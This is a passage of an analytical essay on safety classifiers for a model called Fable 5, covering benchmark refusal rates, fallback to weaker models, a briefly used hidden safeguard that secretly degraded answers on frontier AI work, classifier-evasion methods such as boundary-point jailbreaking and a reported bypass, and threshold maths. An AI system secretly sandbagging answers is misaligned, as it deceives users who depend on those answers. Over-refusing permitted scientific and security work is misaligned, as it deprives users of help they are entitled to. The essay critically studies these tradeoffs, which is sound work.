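The scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also suggest that the diverted tasks were not harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives it a pass rate of 23.8% on the tasks that Fable completed alone and 24.0% when the diverted tasks are included, so GPT-5.5 must have done slightly better on the diverted tasks than on the others. If Fable would also have done about equally well on both groups, diverting a task lowered its chance of success by about 5 percentage points, or nearly a quarter of what it would otherwise have been.

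This estimate is very uncertain. Snorkel AI, which helps to fund the exam, lists 122 reference tasks in version 1.1. The evaluators reported that Fable refused 35% of the tasks. If the June test was about the same size as version 1.1, about 43 tasks were diverted, and 5 points is about two of them. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. With 35% of tasks diverted, the combined pass rate should be about 21.0%, but the evaluators reported 22.0%, which would mean that only about 15% were diverted. The evaluators may have used different sets of tasks for different figures.

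### A stricter classifier in July

Mercor's before-and-after comparison avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. Anthropic had warned that its new cybersecurity classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and nearly all of the July drop came from debugging. On tasks that involved connecting software systems, the success rate fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%.

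Mercor also tested Opus 4.8, which makes it possible to estimate how many tasks fell back. Fable 5 averaged about 65.5% in June and 54.8% in July, and Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. If each additional fallback replaced a typical Fable result with a typical Opus result, it lowered the score on that task by about 20 points on average. To lower the overall average by 10.7 points, the new classifier would have had to make about half of all tasks fall back.

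If the true share was smaller, each fallback must have reduced performance by more than the average difference between the models. That is plausible, since Fable's lead may be larger in debugging than elsewhere, and switching models mid-task can lose progress. A count of the fallbacks would show which explanation is right. Even so, the result is some of the best evidence that a stricter detector made a product worse at ordinary work, because it doesn't depend on comparing flagged tasks with unflagged ones. Fable 5 still beat Opus 4.8 by 9.5 points, so programmers were better off with the guarded model than with its fallback.

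### Which biology tasks got through

LatchBio's tests show which scientists the blocks affect. Fable 5.1 answered only seven of the 100 tasks in the TxBench-PP benchmark. It refused nearly all the biosecurity and drug development tasks, and almost all questions about how viruses escape the immune system or how bacteria resist antibiotics. It never refused tasks about common laboratory animals, such as zebrafish and mice, and seldom refused to write routine code to prepare data for analysis.

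Much of this follows from Anthropic's rules, which deliberately cover virology and drug design, but other refusals are harder to explain as policy. Fable 5.1 refused to interpret how many copies of a disease-related gene a person carries, or how someone's genes affect their response to a drug, though it would count genetic differences. The classifier may mislabel those tasks as dangerous, or they may fall inside the safety margin.

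The refusal rate also depended on the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code. It refused more often in Pi on every benchmark LatchBio tried, whereas Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity. LatchBio doesn't identify the cause, but the classifiers read everything the model reads, and each harness adds different text around the same scientific question. A laboratory using Fable 5.1 might therefore avoid many false alarms by switching from Pi to Claude Code, without changing its questions or its model.

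## Whether the user is told

When Fable 5 passes a flagged request to an Opus model in Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice. A company could instead weaken the answer without telling the user, who might then rely on it, unaware of the false alarm.

### What a notice is worth

Suppose an engineer asks for help with a slow program, the detector fires by mistake, and the weakened answer wastes two working days. With a notice, the engineer might have got a better answer from another model in ten minutes. The same false alarm wastes almost 100 times as much time without the notice.

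Users also need to be notified of an intervention to complain about it effectively. OpenAI asks people who report a mistaken block to include the exact safety message they received. Someone who got no message can't include one, and probably doesn't know there is anything to report.

Notices also make test results easier to interpret. When Anthropic ran both versions of its model on Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, the system fell back to Opus 4.8. If fallback explains the whole gap, it lowered the success rate on those trials by about 18 percentage points (3.7 / 0.209). If the safeguard had been invisible, a tester would have seen only the lower score and might have published it as the model's own score.

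Even when a safeguard is visible, the person who asked the question may not learn that it was triggered. Developers who build products on Fable can see in the response that a fallback occurred, but they decide whether to tell their users.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

In its launch announcement for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic listed three areas that its classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a request in these areas went to Opus 4.8. The announcement did not mention a fourth area, which Anthropic described on page 13 of the 319-page system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests.

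The fourth area was "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples included the software that runs a model's initial training and the design of AI chips. Fable would keep answering these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. The methods included changing the prompt, steering, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of the model's parameters. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the next day, reproduces Anthropic's passage describing this policy.

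Anthropic gave two reasons. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards. It also wanted a technical barrier against the people most willing to break its terms of service, which already banned the use of Claude to develop competing models.

Critics protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, calling the hidden limit "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Some critics objected to the restriction itself as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else who tried to do it.

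Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June it had revised the system card. Flagged requests about frontier development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests did, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the whole category. The change also doesn't address Howard's complaint, since other developers still get the weaker model.

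### What Anthropic announced and what anyone measured

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This forecast counted correct flags as well as false alarms, so if it was right, false alarms would have weakened at most about 300 answers per million requests.

The rate could still have been high for the organisations concerned. If they received all the flags, the safeguard would have affected 3% of their requests if they sent 1% of all traffic, and 30% if they sent only 0.1%.

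In the passage, Anthropic gave no figure for how much worse the answers would be, and said only that it expected little effect on the model's behaviour beyond the intended loss of effectiveness. In the revised card, Anthropic adds that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, along with apparent distress. With the version Anthropic launched, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did without the safeguard, but this comparison doesn't measure how useful the weakened answers were.

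Some news reports did not clearly distinguish the announcement of the hidden safeguard from evidence of its effects. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* states that researchers found Fable quietly sending requests to a lesser model, but Anthropic had written that the hidden safeguard would not switch models. Futurism quotes a complaint that Fable's filters were already affecting research on running AI models on graphics chips. The complaint may be accurate, but one of the visible classifiers could have been responsible. A user who noticed a block had probably not encountered the hidden safeguard, which was supposed to leave no sign.

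### Visibility and precision

Anthropic defended its original choice as a way to reduce false alarms. In the statement that Willison reproduces, it said that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said it could aim hidden safeguards more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

The argument makes sense because an attacker who is told that a detector has flagged a dangerous request can change the wording and try again. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method that the UK AI Security Institute published for finding ways past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers by repeatedly revising prompts according to whether the classifier flags them. A developer who expects this kind of search may choose a wider safety margin, so that a small change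 of wording doesn't get a request through.

If the user is notified, an attacker learns after one attempt that a safeguard is active. If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker has to judge whether answers are worse than they should be, which can take many attempts. For example, if the safeguard cuts the model's success rate on a task from 80% to 60%, then by a standard calculation an attacker would need about 80 attempts with the safeguard active and 80 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

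An honest user needs those 160 attempts too. A rival laboratory might be willing to run them, but a doctoral student probably never would. In the comments on the essay, one reader predicted that Chinese developers would learn to recognise weakened answers within hours. Another doubted it, because a developer who had never seen the model's full ability would have nothing to compare them with. The second reader has a point, but honest users face the same obstacle, and most have less time and money to overcome it.

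Anthropic evidently expected the visible version to cause more false alarms. A spokesperson told Goldman that users "may experience more false positives" while the company refined the classifiers. In the revised card, Anthropic wrote that it had prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner and would improve precision later. Both statements fit the tradeoff Anthropic described, but neither includes false-alarm rates for the hidden and visible versions.

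One reader of the essay reported a visible false alarm soon after the change. Fable had switched to Opus 4.8 while the reader was checking possibly faulty mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that the reader would not have known about the switch without the notice. The false alarm may have done almost no harm, but the reader didn't see what Fable would have written, so an error that only Fable would have caught could have gone unnoticed.

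### The cost to people the detector never flags

The formula for total harm given earlier counts only flagged requests, because a gated intervention leaves the others unchanged. Secrecy breaks that assumption. People who know that a system may weaken some answers without notice have a reason to doubt all of them, so the formula needs another term:

total harm = (false alarms × average loss) + (requests that users doubt × average cost of the doubt)

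In an invented example, users send a million benign requests. A hidden safeguard raises 100 false alarms, and a visible one raises 500 because it has to resist probing. The user loses ten minutes to each visible false alarm, and either 20 minutes or two hours to each hidden one, depending on how much the safeguard weakens the answer. Users also doubt 10,000 correct answers about AI development and spend an extra minute checking each.

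| | Loss from false alarms | Cost of doubt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 83 hours | 0 | 83 hours |
| Hidden, mild weakening | 33 hours | 167 hours | 200 hours |
| Hidden, severe weakening | 200 hours | 167 hours | 367 hours |

The mild hidden safeguard would do less harm than the visible one if it didn't also create doubt among users. Anthropic's claim of greater precision could therefore be correct without justifying the secrecy. The result would be different if few people knew or cared about the policy, but a company that relied on its users' ignorance would be hard to trust on other matters.

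*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives some evidence that the doubt was real. It describes conversations with many AI safety researchers in the day after the release. Almost none of them could work out whether their research would trigger the safeguard, and they were very hesitant to use Fable. These were the writer's friends, speaking at the height of the controversy, so they may not represent researchers in general. But their uncertainty was reasonable, because safety research often involves training language models and studying how they work. A measure meant to make AI development safer would thus have hindered some of the people working towards that goal.

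Secrecy also makes a detector harder to improve. According to the essay, complaints from users helped Anthropic reduce false alarms in its earlier safeguards. Users can't complain about false alarms they don't know about, and outsiders can't count them. Outsiders also couldn't easily tell whether a general decline in the quality of answers came from the model or from a safeguard that had quietly become broader. Anthropic could still have reviewed a sample of flagged requests itself, but a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a request for help with training software came from a competitor or a university course.

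### Unannounced switching at OpenAI

Users of OpenAI's Codex could discover that they had been switched to a less capable model, but they might easily miss it. According to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, GPT-5.2 took over flagged cybersecurity requests from the more capable GPT-5.3-Codex. The company warned that its systems might occasionally flag legitimate cybersecurity work or unrelated work. When OpenAI wrote that page, only the latest test version of the command-line program displayed a notice of the switch. The company expected to add notices to its other Codex products within days.

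In the Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a subscriber reports that Codex, which they had been using since the morning, suddenly became slower and felt different in the afternoon. The subscriber turned on detailed logs, and an entry from 12 February listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had responded. According to a follow-up comment, the switching later resumed even though the subscriber had verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access.

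This is one person's account, and the log entry doesn't show why the switch happened. The account does fit OpenAI's description of the system at the time. OpenAI had published the policy before it had finished adding the notices, so a user could know that switching was possible without knowing that it had just happened.

Users still had a far better chance of finding out with Codex than with the first version of Fable's safeguard. They could see in the logs which model had answered, so anyone suspicious could check in a minute or two. OpenAI also provided a command for reporting false positives. Anthropic had deliberately left out the notice, and a log of model names would not have helped, because the weakened answer still came from Fable.

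ChatGPT users had a similar dispute with OpenAI in autumn 2025. The company had begun testing a system that sent individual messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model from the one the user had selected. OpenAI said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. That helps only people who suspect a switch, and someone in the middle of an upsetting conversation may be unlikely to ask.

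### Guarantees about how a model runs

In Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave, Anthropic tells the model to make any failure to help clear "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the hidden safeguard plausibly conflicted with this commitment. Anthropic could train the model to be open about its limits and then have the surrounding system secretly weaken its answers.

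Forethought, a research organisation, wants companies to make promises about the whole system as well as the model. A company could pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter or degrade answers under certain conditions. It could also replace its model specification with a "system spec" covering everything that happens between the user's request and the answer. Employees who discovered a violation would have a clear basis for reporting it.

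Even if restrictions on AI research are justified, Forethought's concern remains that the same technique could make a model less honest about one sensitive question, or biased towards one government, with no change to its published training goals. A company could aim such a change at a single political group or person and remove it quickly, which would make it much harder to discover than a change to the model's training. Once companies had built the technique, governments might also press them to use it.

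To protect people from the harm described here, a pledge of this kind would have to promise users a notice each time the company weakens an answer. Anthropic disclosed its policy in a long document that many users would never open. Forethought anticipates this problem by asking companies to display any conditional interventions prominently. But a company could announce prominently that it sometimes weakens answers and still not tell a user when it has weakened theirs.

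Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a company was keeping its word. Forethought concedes that voluntary pledges offer rather weak protection and expects third-party verification to replace them. Even a weak pledge has some value, because a company that broke it would risk being exposed by its own staff.

### When secrecy might be worth it

A company can tell users each time a detector flags a request while keeping its threshold and training examples secret. Hiding the flags is harder to defend, but it could be worthwhile if attackers could make thousands of attempts and one success would be catastrophic. The case for hiding them is stronger if the hidden safeguard flags far fewer harmless requests than a visible one would, and if its mistakes do little damage.

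*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* asks why, if hidden safeguards resist attack better, Anthropic did not use them for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous. One possible answer is that a weakened reply still gives some help, which might be acceptable when the aim is to slow a competitor down but not when the user is trying to make a weapon. If that is right, hidden weakening is least suitable for the dangers that would best justify secrecy.

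A delayed notice might keep some of the benefits of both approaches. If users learned a day later that a safeguard had weakened an answer, a researcher could usually correct the work before publishing it. An attacker who needed 500 rounds of trial and error, each depending on the result of the last, would take more than a year. The delay would be less effective against someone who could run many searches at once, and the notice would come too late for a user who had to act on the answer the same afternoon.

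## Where to set the threshold when the two errors differ in cost

A developer who lowers a detector's threshold catches more dangerous requests but also flags more benign ones. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous request than to flag a benign one.

### The basic rule

Suppose an intervention costs c when it fires on a benign request (the loss per false alarm) and averts harm b when it fires on a dangerous one. For any single request, the expected benefit of intervening is the probability of danger times b. The expected cost is the probability that the request is benign times c. The benefit is larger when:

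probability of danger > c / (c + b)

If blocking a harmless request does 1 unit of harm and blocking a dangerous one prevents 10,000 units, the developer should block any request whose probability of being dangerous exceeds 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. That includes a request that is 99.98% likely to be harmless.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule and applies the same reasoning to a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. If the bank refuses an honest customer, it loses a 2% fee and $20 of goodwill. If it refuses a fraudster, it saves the payment and another $20 by preventing further fraud. For a $1,000 payment, c is $40 and b is $1,020, so the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud is above 3.8%. For a $50 payment, the threshold is 23%. An AI company could likewise use a much lower threshold for virology than for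 school biology, where there is little harm to avert.

A low threshold can be right even if most flags are wrong. The detector in the earlier base-rate example made 99 correct flags and about 5,000 false alarms per million requests. If each false alarm does 1 unit of harm and each correct flag prevents 10,000, the false alarms do about 5,000 units of harm and the correct flags prevent 990,000. Lowering the threshold further would be worthwhile as long as each additional dangerous request caught came with fewer than 10,000 additional false alarms.

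### Measuring the harm averted

Elkan warns that it is easy to mistakenly measure different costs from different baselines. Here, both c and b are measured against what would happen if the system did not intervene. The harm averted is therefore usually less than all the harm an attacker could do. If the attacker could quickly get the same help from another model, blocking the request averts almost no harm.

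This matters for a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could also identify these vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration. If blocking such a request averts only 1 unit of harm and a false alarm also does 1 unit of harm, the threshold is 50% rather than 0.01%.

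The harm that blocking a request averts can also shrink over time. In a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic describes a hypothetical jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, because the example assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. In June 2026, according to SC Media, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release models as capable as Mythos, with fewer protections, within six to 12 months. If they do, blocking the same requests on Fable will avert less harm, and Anthropic should raise its thresholds.

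### Choosing among several interventions

Fallback harms a benign user less than a full block does, but it may also avert slightly less harm, because the weaker model could still give an attacker some help. Suppose fallback does 0.2 units of harm to a benign user and averts 9,000 units when the danger is real. Fallback is then better than doing nothing if the probability of danger is above 0.2/9,000.2, or about 0.002%.

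A full block does 0.8 units more harm than fallback on a benign request and prevents 1,000 units more harm on a dangerous one, so it is better only when the probability that the request is dangerous is above 0.8/1,000.8, or about 0.08%.

| Probability of danger | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.002% | Answer normally |
| 0.002% to 0.08% | Fall back to the weaker model |
| Above 0.08% | Block |

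If blocking were the only option, the developer would block every request above 0.01%. With fallback available, users whose requests fall between 0.01% and 0.08% get a weaker answer instead of none, but so do users between 0.002% and 0.01%, who would otherwise have received the best answer.

Adding a fallback can therefore increase the number of false alarms while reducing the total harm they do. Suppose a service receives 3,000 benign requests with an estimated probability of being harmful between 0.002% and 0.01%, 1,500 between 0.01% and 0.08%, and 500 above 0.08%. If the service can only block, it blocks the 2,000 requests above 0.01%, which does 2,000 units of harm at 1 unit each. If it can also use the fallback, it raises 5,000 false alarms but does only 1,400 units of harm, because it sends 4,500 requests to the fallback at 0.2 units each and blocks only 500.

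A milder intervention is useful only if it averts enough harm for its cost. If steering cost 0.2 but averted only 1,000 in harm, it would beat doing nothing at probabilities above about 0.02%, but blocking is already worthwhile above 0.01%, so steering would never be the best choice.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The rule requires a probability, and a detector's score may not be one, even if it lies between 0 and 1. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often the danger is real. For example, 1% of the requests it scores at 1% should be dangerous. A detector can rank requests well without being calibrated. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates this with a model that predicts cancer. Dividing all its predictions by ten would leave the ranking unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk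 would be told it was 4% and might decline a biopsy.

Detectors often need correction because their training data contain far more dangerous examples than real traffic does. Elkan gives a formula for this, which is simplest in terms of odds (the probability of danger divided by the probability that the request is benign):

real odds = odds from the score × (odds of danger in real traffic / odds of danger in training)

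Suppose half of a detector's training examples were dangerous, but only one in 10,000 real requests is. A score of 50% then means a real request has about a 0.01% chance of being dangerous, and a score of 99% means about a 1% chance. The developer in the earlier example should therefore start using the fallback when this detector's score reaches about 18%, and block at about 89%.

The costs of the two errors determine the probability of danger at which a developer should act, and the base rate determines which score corresponds to that probability. If blocking is the only intervention and one request in 10,000 is dangerous, this detector should block at a score of about 50%. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, it should block at 9%, and if only one in a million were, at 99%.

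Elkan's correction assumes that real traffic differs from the training data only in its proportions of dangerous and benign requests, and that the requests within each class resemble the training examples. This assumption often fails for safety detectors, because models write many of the training examples and attackers change their wording to avoid detection. For classifiers that rank examples well but give distorted probabilities, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment.

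That is very hard at a probability of 0.01%. The developer would have to collect requests with scores near the threshold and count how many were dangerous. By the 3/n approximation given earlier, finding no dangerous requests among 30,000 would show only that the probability is likely below 0.01%. Reviewers also often cannot tell from the text whether a request is dangerous.

### When nobody can price the harm

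It is hard to say how many lost answers would be as bad as one successful attack. Developers can avoid the question by capping the false-alarm rate and catching as many dangerous requests as possible within that limit. Alfano and colleagues, for example, allowed their probe to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations. A cap protects users, but it doesn't reflect how bad the danger is. A developer who applied the same cap everywhere would tolerate as many false alarms to stop insults as to stop biological weapons.

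A developer can instead require a minimum catch rate, as Schwarz did. This puts no limit on the harm to benign users, and Schwarz's probes flagged most of the harmless requests that shared a topic with a harmful one.

Both approaches imply a judgment about how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, even if the developer never states it. Suppose a cap stops the developer from lowering the threshold further, and catching one more dangerous request would have brought 2,000 more false alarms. The developer is then acting as if a missed danger were no worse than 2,000 lost answers. If the danger in question seems far worse than that, the cap is too strict.

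A decision curve compares detectors over a range of prices. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would perform no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is a 10% risk, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Other doctors and patients have different priorities, so the curve shows how well each method of choosing patients performs at every reasonable threshold. It also includes the options of testing everyone and testing no one. For an AI safety detector, the measure is:

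net benefit = dangerous requests caught − false alarms × (c / b)

Two hypothetical detectors each screen the same million requests, 100 of them dangerous. Detector A, from the base-rate example, catches 99 of the dangerous requests and raises about 5,000 false alarms. Detector B catches 90 and raises about 500.

| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | Net benefit of blocking everything |
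|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −401 | 40 | −99,890 |
| 100 | 49 | 85 | −9,899 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 89.5 | −900 |
| 10,000 | 98.5 | 90 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 90 | 99 |

Blocking nothing always scores 0, so if a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, detector A is worse than having no detector. A catches nine more dangerous requests than B and raises about 4,500 more false alarms, so the two are equally good when a miss is 500 times as bad. People who disagree widely about how much worse a miss is can still agree on A if they all think it is much more than 500 times as bad.

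The last row shows a problem with arguing that a catastrophe is too terrible to weigh against inconvenience. When a miss is about a million times as bad as a false alarm, blocking everything does as well as using detector A. Anyone who thinks a miss is even worse than that has to explain why the company should release the model at all.

### Fable 5's safety margin

If missing a danger is thousands of times worse than a false alarm, the rule requires a developer to block many requests that are almost certainly harmless. Developers use a safety margin for this reason, and Anthropic says it gave Fable 5 a much larger one than it used in any earlier launch.

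The margin extends well into what Anthropic calls low-risk dual use, which includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects its classifiers to allow many of these requests but says they still block "a large fraction" so that fewer high-risk requests get through.

Anthropic describes the margin with diagrams that have no numerical scale, and they don't give the probability of danger at which the classifier fires or how harmful the company assumed each kind of error to be. Outsiders therefore cannot use the rule to check whether the margin is too wide. Patro, whose plan to rewrite a genetics program set off a classifier, refers to reports that it is "stupendously miscalibrated". Blocking many harmless requests does not show that a classifier is miscalibrated in the statistical sense, because a perfectly calibrated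 one with a very low threshold would also block many of them.

The margin also protects against attackers who reword their requests, which the basic rule doesn't account for because it treats each score as fixed. Suppose dangerous requests usually score 90 out of 100, and a certain jailbreak lowers their scores by 30. They would get past a threshold of 70 but not one of 50. Anthropic similarly argues that a minor jailbreak may get an attacker only as far as the requests in the margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful. But the lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 50 and 70, and a jailbreak that lowered scores by 50 would get past both thresholds.

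### The July and August changes

A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, building a better detector or changing the rules about what to block. Suppose a biology detector flags 40% of benign biology questions and catches 99% of dangerous ones. Raising the threshold might cut the false-alarm rate to 6% but lower the catch rate to 85%. A better detector might also cut false alarms to 6% while still catching 99% of dangerous questions. Honest users would notice no difference between the two changes, but out of every 1,000 dangerous requests, the detector with the raised threshold would miss 150 and the better detector would miss 10.

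To tell these changes apart, an outsider needs both error rates, measured on the same requests before and after the change. Anthropic's announcements about Fable 5 do not provide them:

| Change | Evidence about dangerous requests | Evidence about benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| June launch | An automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time on mostly simple cyber tasks, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8 | The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, including correct flags |
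| July cybersecurity classifier | It blocked the technique that Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases | It flagged benign coding and debugging requests "more often", with no figure |
| August biology classifier | It would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, with no figure | Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% |

In July and August, Anthropic gave a figure only for the kind of error it had reduced.

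The July figure covers only one technique, so it does not give the catch rate for dangerous requests in general. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about attacks, but it does not show how much the new classifier improved protection. Mercor's benchmark results suggest considerable harm to ordinary debugging.

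Anthropic says the reported technique exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Blocking it therefore averted little harm, and the basic rule would hardly justify interrupting more everyday programming to block it. But Anthropic trained the classifier while US export controls barred it from offering Fable 5 to foreign nationals. It had withdrawn the model from everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. If the new classifier helped persuade the government to lift the controls, its benefits included restoring access to the whole model. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government on the classifier, but does not say whether the government required the classifier before it would lift the controls.

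The August change combined all three ways of reducing false alarms. Anthropic rewrote the rules and says it made the classifier better at distinguishing benign questions from dual-use ones. It also shows that the boundary moved so that the classifier allows more. Its announcement doesn't include how often either version missed dangers.

In August, Anthropic described the 85% figure as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* described the figure as the fall in how often the safeguards fired on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two measures would be nearly equal if such requests caused almost all the fallbacks. Otherwise, the September figure doesn't show how much false alarms fell for people asking harmless questions at a more advanced level.

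The September announcement also shows how a change of rules can look like better detection. Anthropic says the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because it now lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Stopping those blocks did not require a more accurate detector. Users with harmless requests benefit either way, but the 60% figure doesn't show whether the detector improved.

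### Speed of release against harm to defenders

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, sums up the choice as one between access and catastrophe. Anthropic cites both in defending its wide margin. About a week before the launch, it wrote that making safeguards both strong and precise enough was "a major challenge" and that, as far as it knew, no AI developer had yet met it. It then released Fable 5 with safeguards it considered strong but not precise. Anthropic said waiting for better ones would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

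Anthropic also argues that mistakes in biology could be catastrophic. Its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help not available elsewhere. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

The argument about speed is strong if the alternative was no release. A biologist whose questions all went to Opus 4.8 in June was hardly worse off than if Fable 5 had not yet come out, and everyone else got a better model weeks earlier. But a company that judges false alarms by comparison with no release must judge missed dangers the same way. Any dangerous request that Fable 5 answered in those weeks would then count as a harm of releasing it early.

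Critics compare the guarded model with what users could have had under a narrower margin. That is the more useful comparison after launch, because the company has to decide each month whether to keep the current margin. Patro eventually finished the rewrite, and the new version of the program already does more than the old one, but the false alarm wasted the time Patro had spent writing a detailed plan for Fable.

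A more serious objection is that blocking defenders can make people less safe. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can use models without safeguards, while organisations that follow the rules use models that may refuse to help. In their study of a student cyber-defence competition, models refused 22.7% of requests about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% of those about responding to attacks. In a live attack, a defender may not have time to rephrase a refused request.

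This objection raises the threshold by raising c. Suppose a wrongly blocked security request costs 1 unit in inconvenience, and one in 1,000 such blocks leaves a weakness that leads to an attack costing 10,000 units. The expected cost of a false alarm is then 11 units instead of 1, so the blocking threshold rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%. The true chance that a block leads to an attack could be much lower, because a blocked defender can often use another model or do the work by hand, and fallback reduces it further. But nobody seems to have measured this chance, and the threshold depends heavily on it.

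Safeguards may also prevent less harm than they appear to. Etay Maor, who works on threat intelligence at the security company Cato Networks, told SC Media that they are "speed bumps rather than barricades". He thinks they are unlikely to stop attackers with the time and resources to keep testing them. If he is right, a wide margin mostly stops less determined attackers, while honest users still face all the false alarms it causes. Slowing an attacker down still has some value, since it gives the AI company more time to notice the attempts.

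Anthropic accepts part of the critics' case and acknowledges the long-held view among security specialists that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. It also gave about 200 organisations early access to Mythos for defensive work, so Fable's margin mainly hurt smaller firms and independent researchers.

The objection seems stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. A company can often fix a software flaw soon after someone finds it, and other models could already find the flaws in the Amazon report. A dangerous virus is much harder to contain after release. Blocking a vaccine researcher can also lead to deaths, but the research can often continue with a weaker model while the AI company develops better safeguards.

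### Checking who is asking

Verifying users can help to distinguish a criminal from an authorised professional who sends the same request. It changes the probability that a request is dangerous without changing the threshold. Suppose 1% of penetration-testing requests from unknown users come from attackers. With the figures used earlier, the developer should block them all, because 1% is well above 0.08%. If verification makes the same request 1,000 times less likely to be dangerous, the probability falls to 0.001%, which is below the 0.002% threshold for fallback, so the developer should answer normally. If verification reduces the probability only a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the developer should use fallback.

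The user has to prove their identity outside the conversation, because anyone can type a claim of authority. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company began testing an identity-based programme in February, partly to reduce the friction that earlier restrictions caused for people working in good faith. The programme still bars verified users from stealing data, creating malware or running destructive tests.

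According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company has offered three levels of access since October 2026:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
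| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Access that could do more harm requires more evidence from the applicant. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs something like a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. This follows from the rule, because a larger b lowers the threshold, so giving access is justified only when the probability of danger is very low.

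Verifying a person once does not guarantee that the same person will send every later request. Anthropic therefore requires multi-factor authentication. It also makes organisations with Defense Access replace their programs' access keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key could be used only briefly. From 15 December 2026, the company will stop accepting long-lived keys. It also retains most participants' data to look for misuse.

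Some requests remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and anything with a stated malicious purpose. Verifying users helps little here, because a request to extort money is dangerous whoever sends it. Approved users may still trigger false alarms while doing permitted work.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers access to Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research. By September 2026, the program had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to apply. Biologists without access must rely on Fable's weaker fallback models for much of their work. Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research, and warns cybersecurity users to expect high fallback rates.

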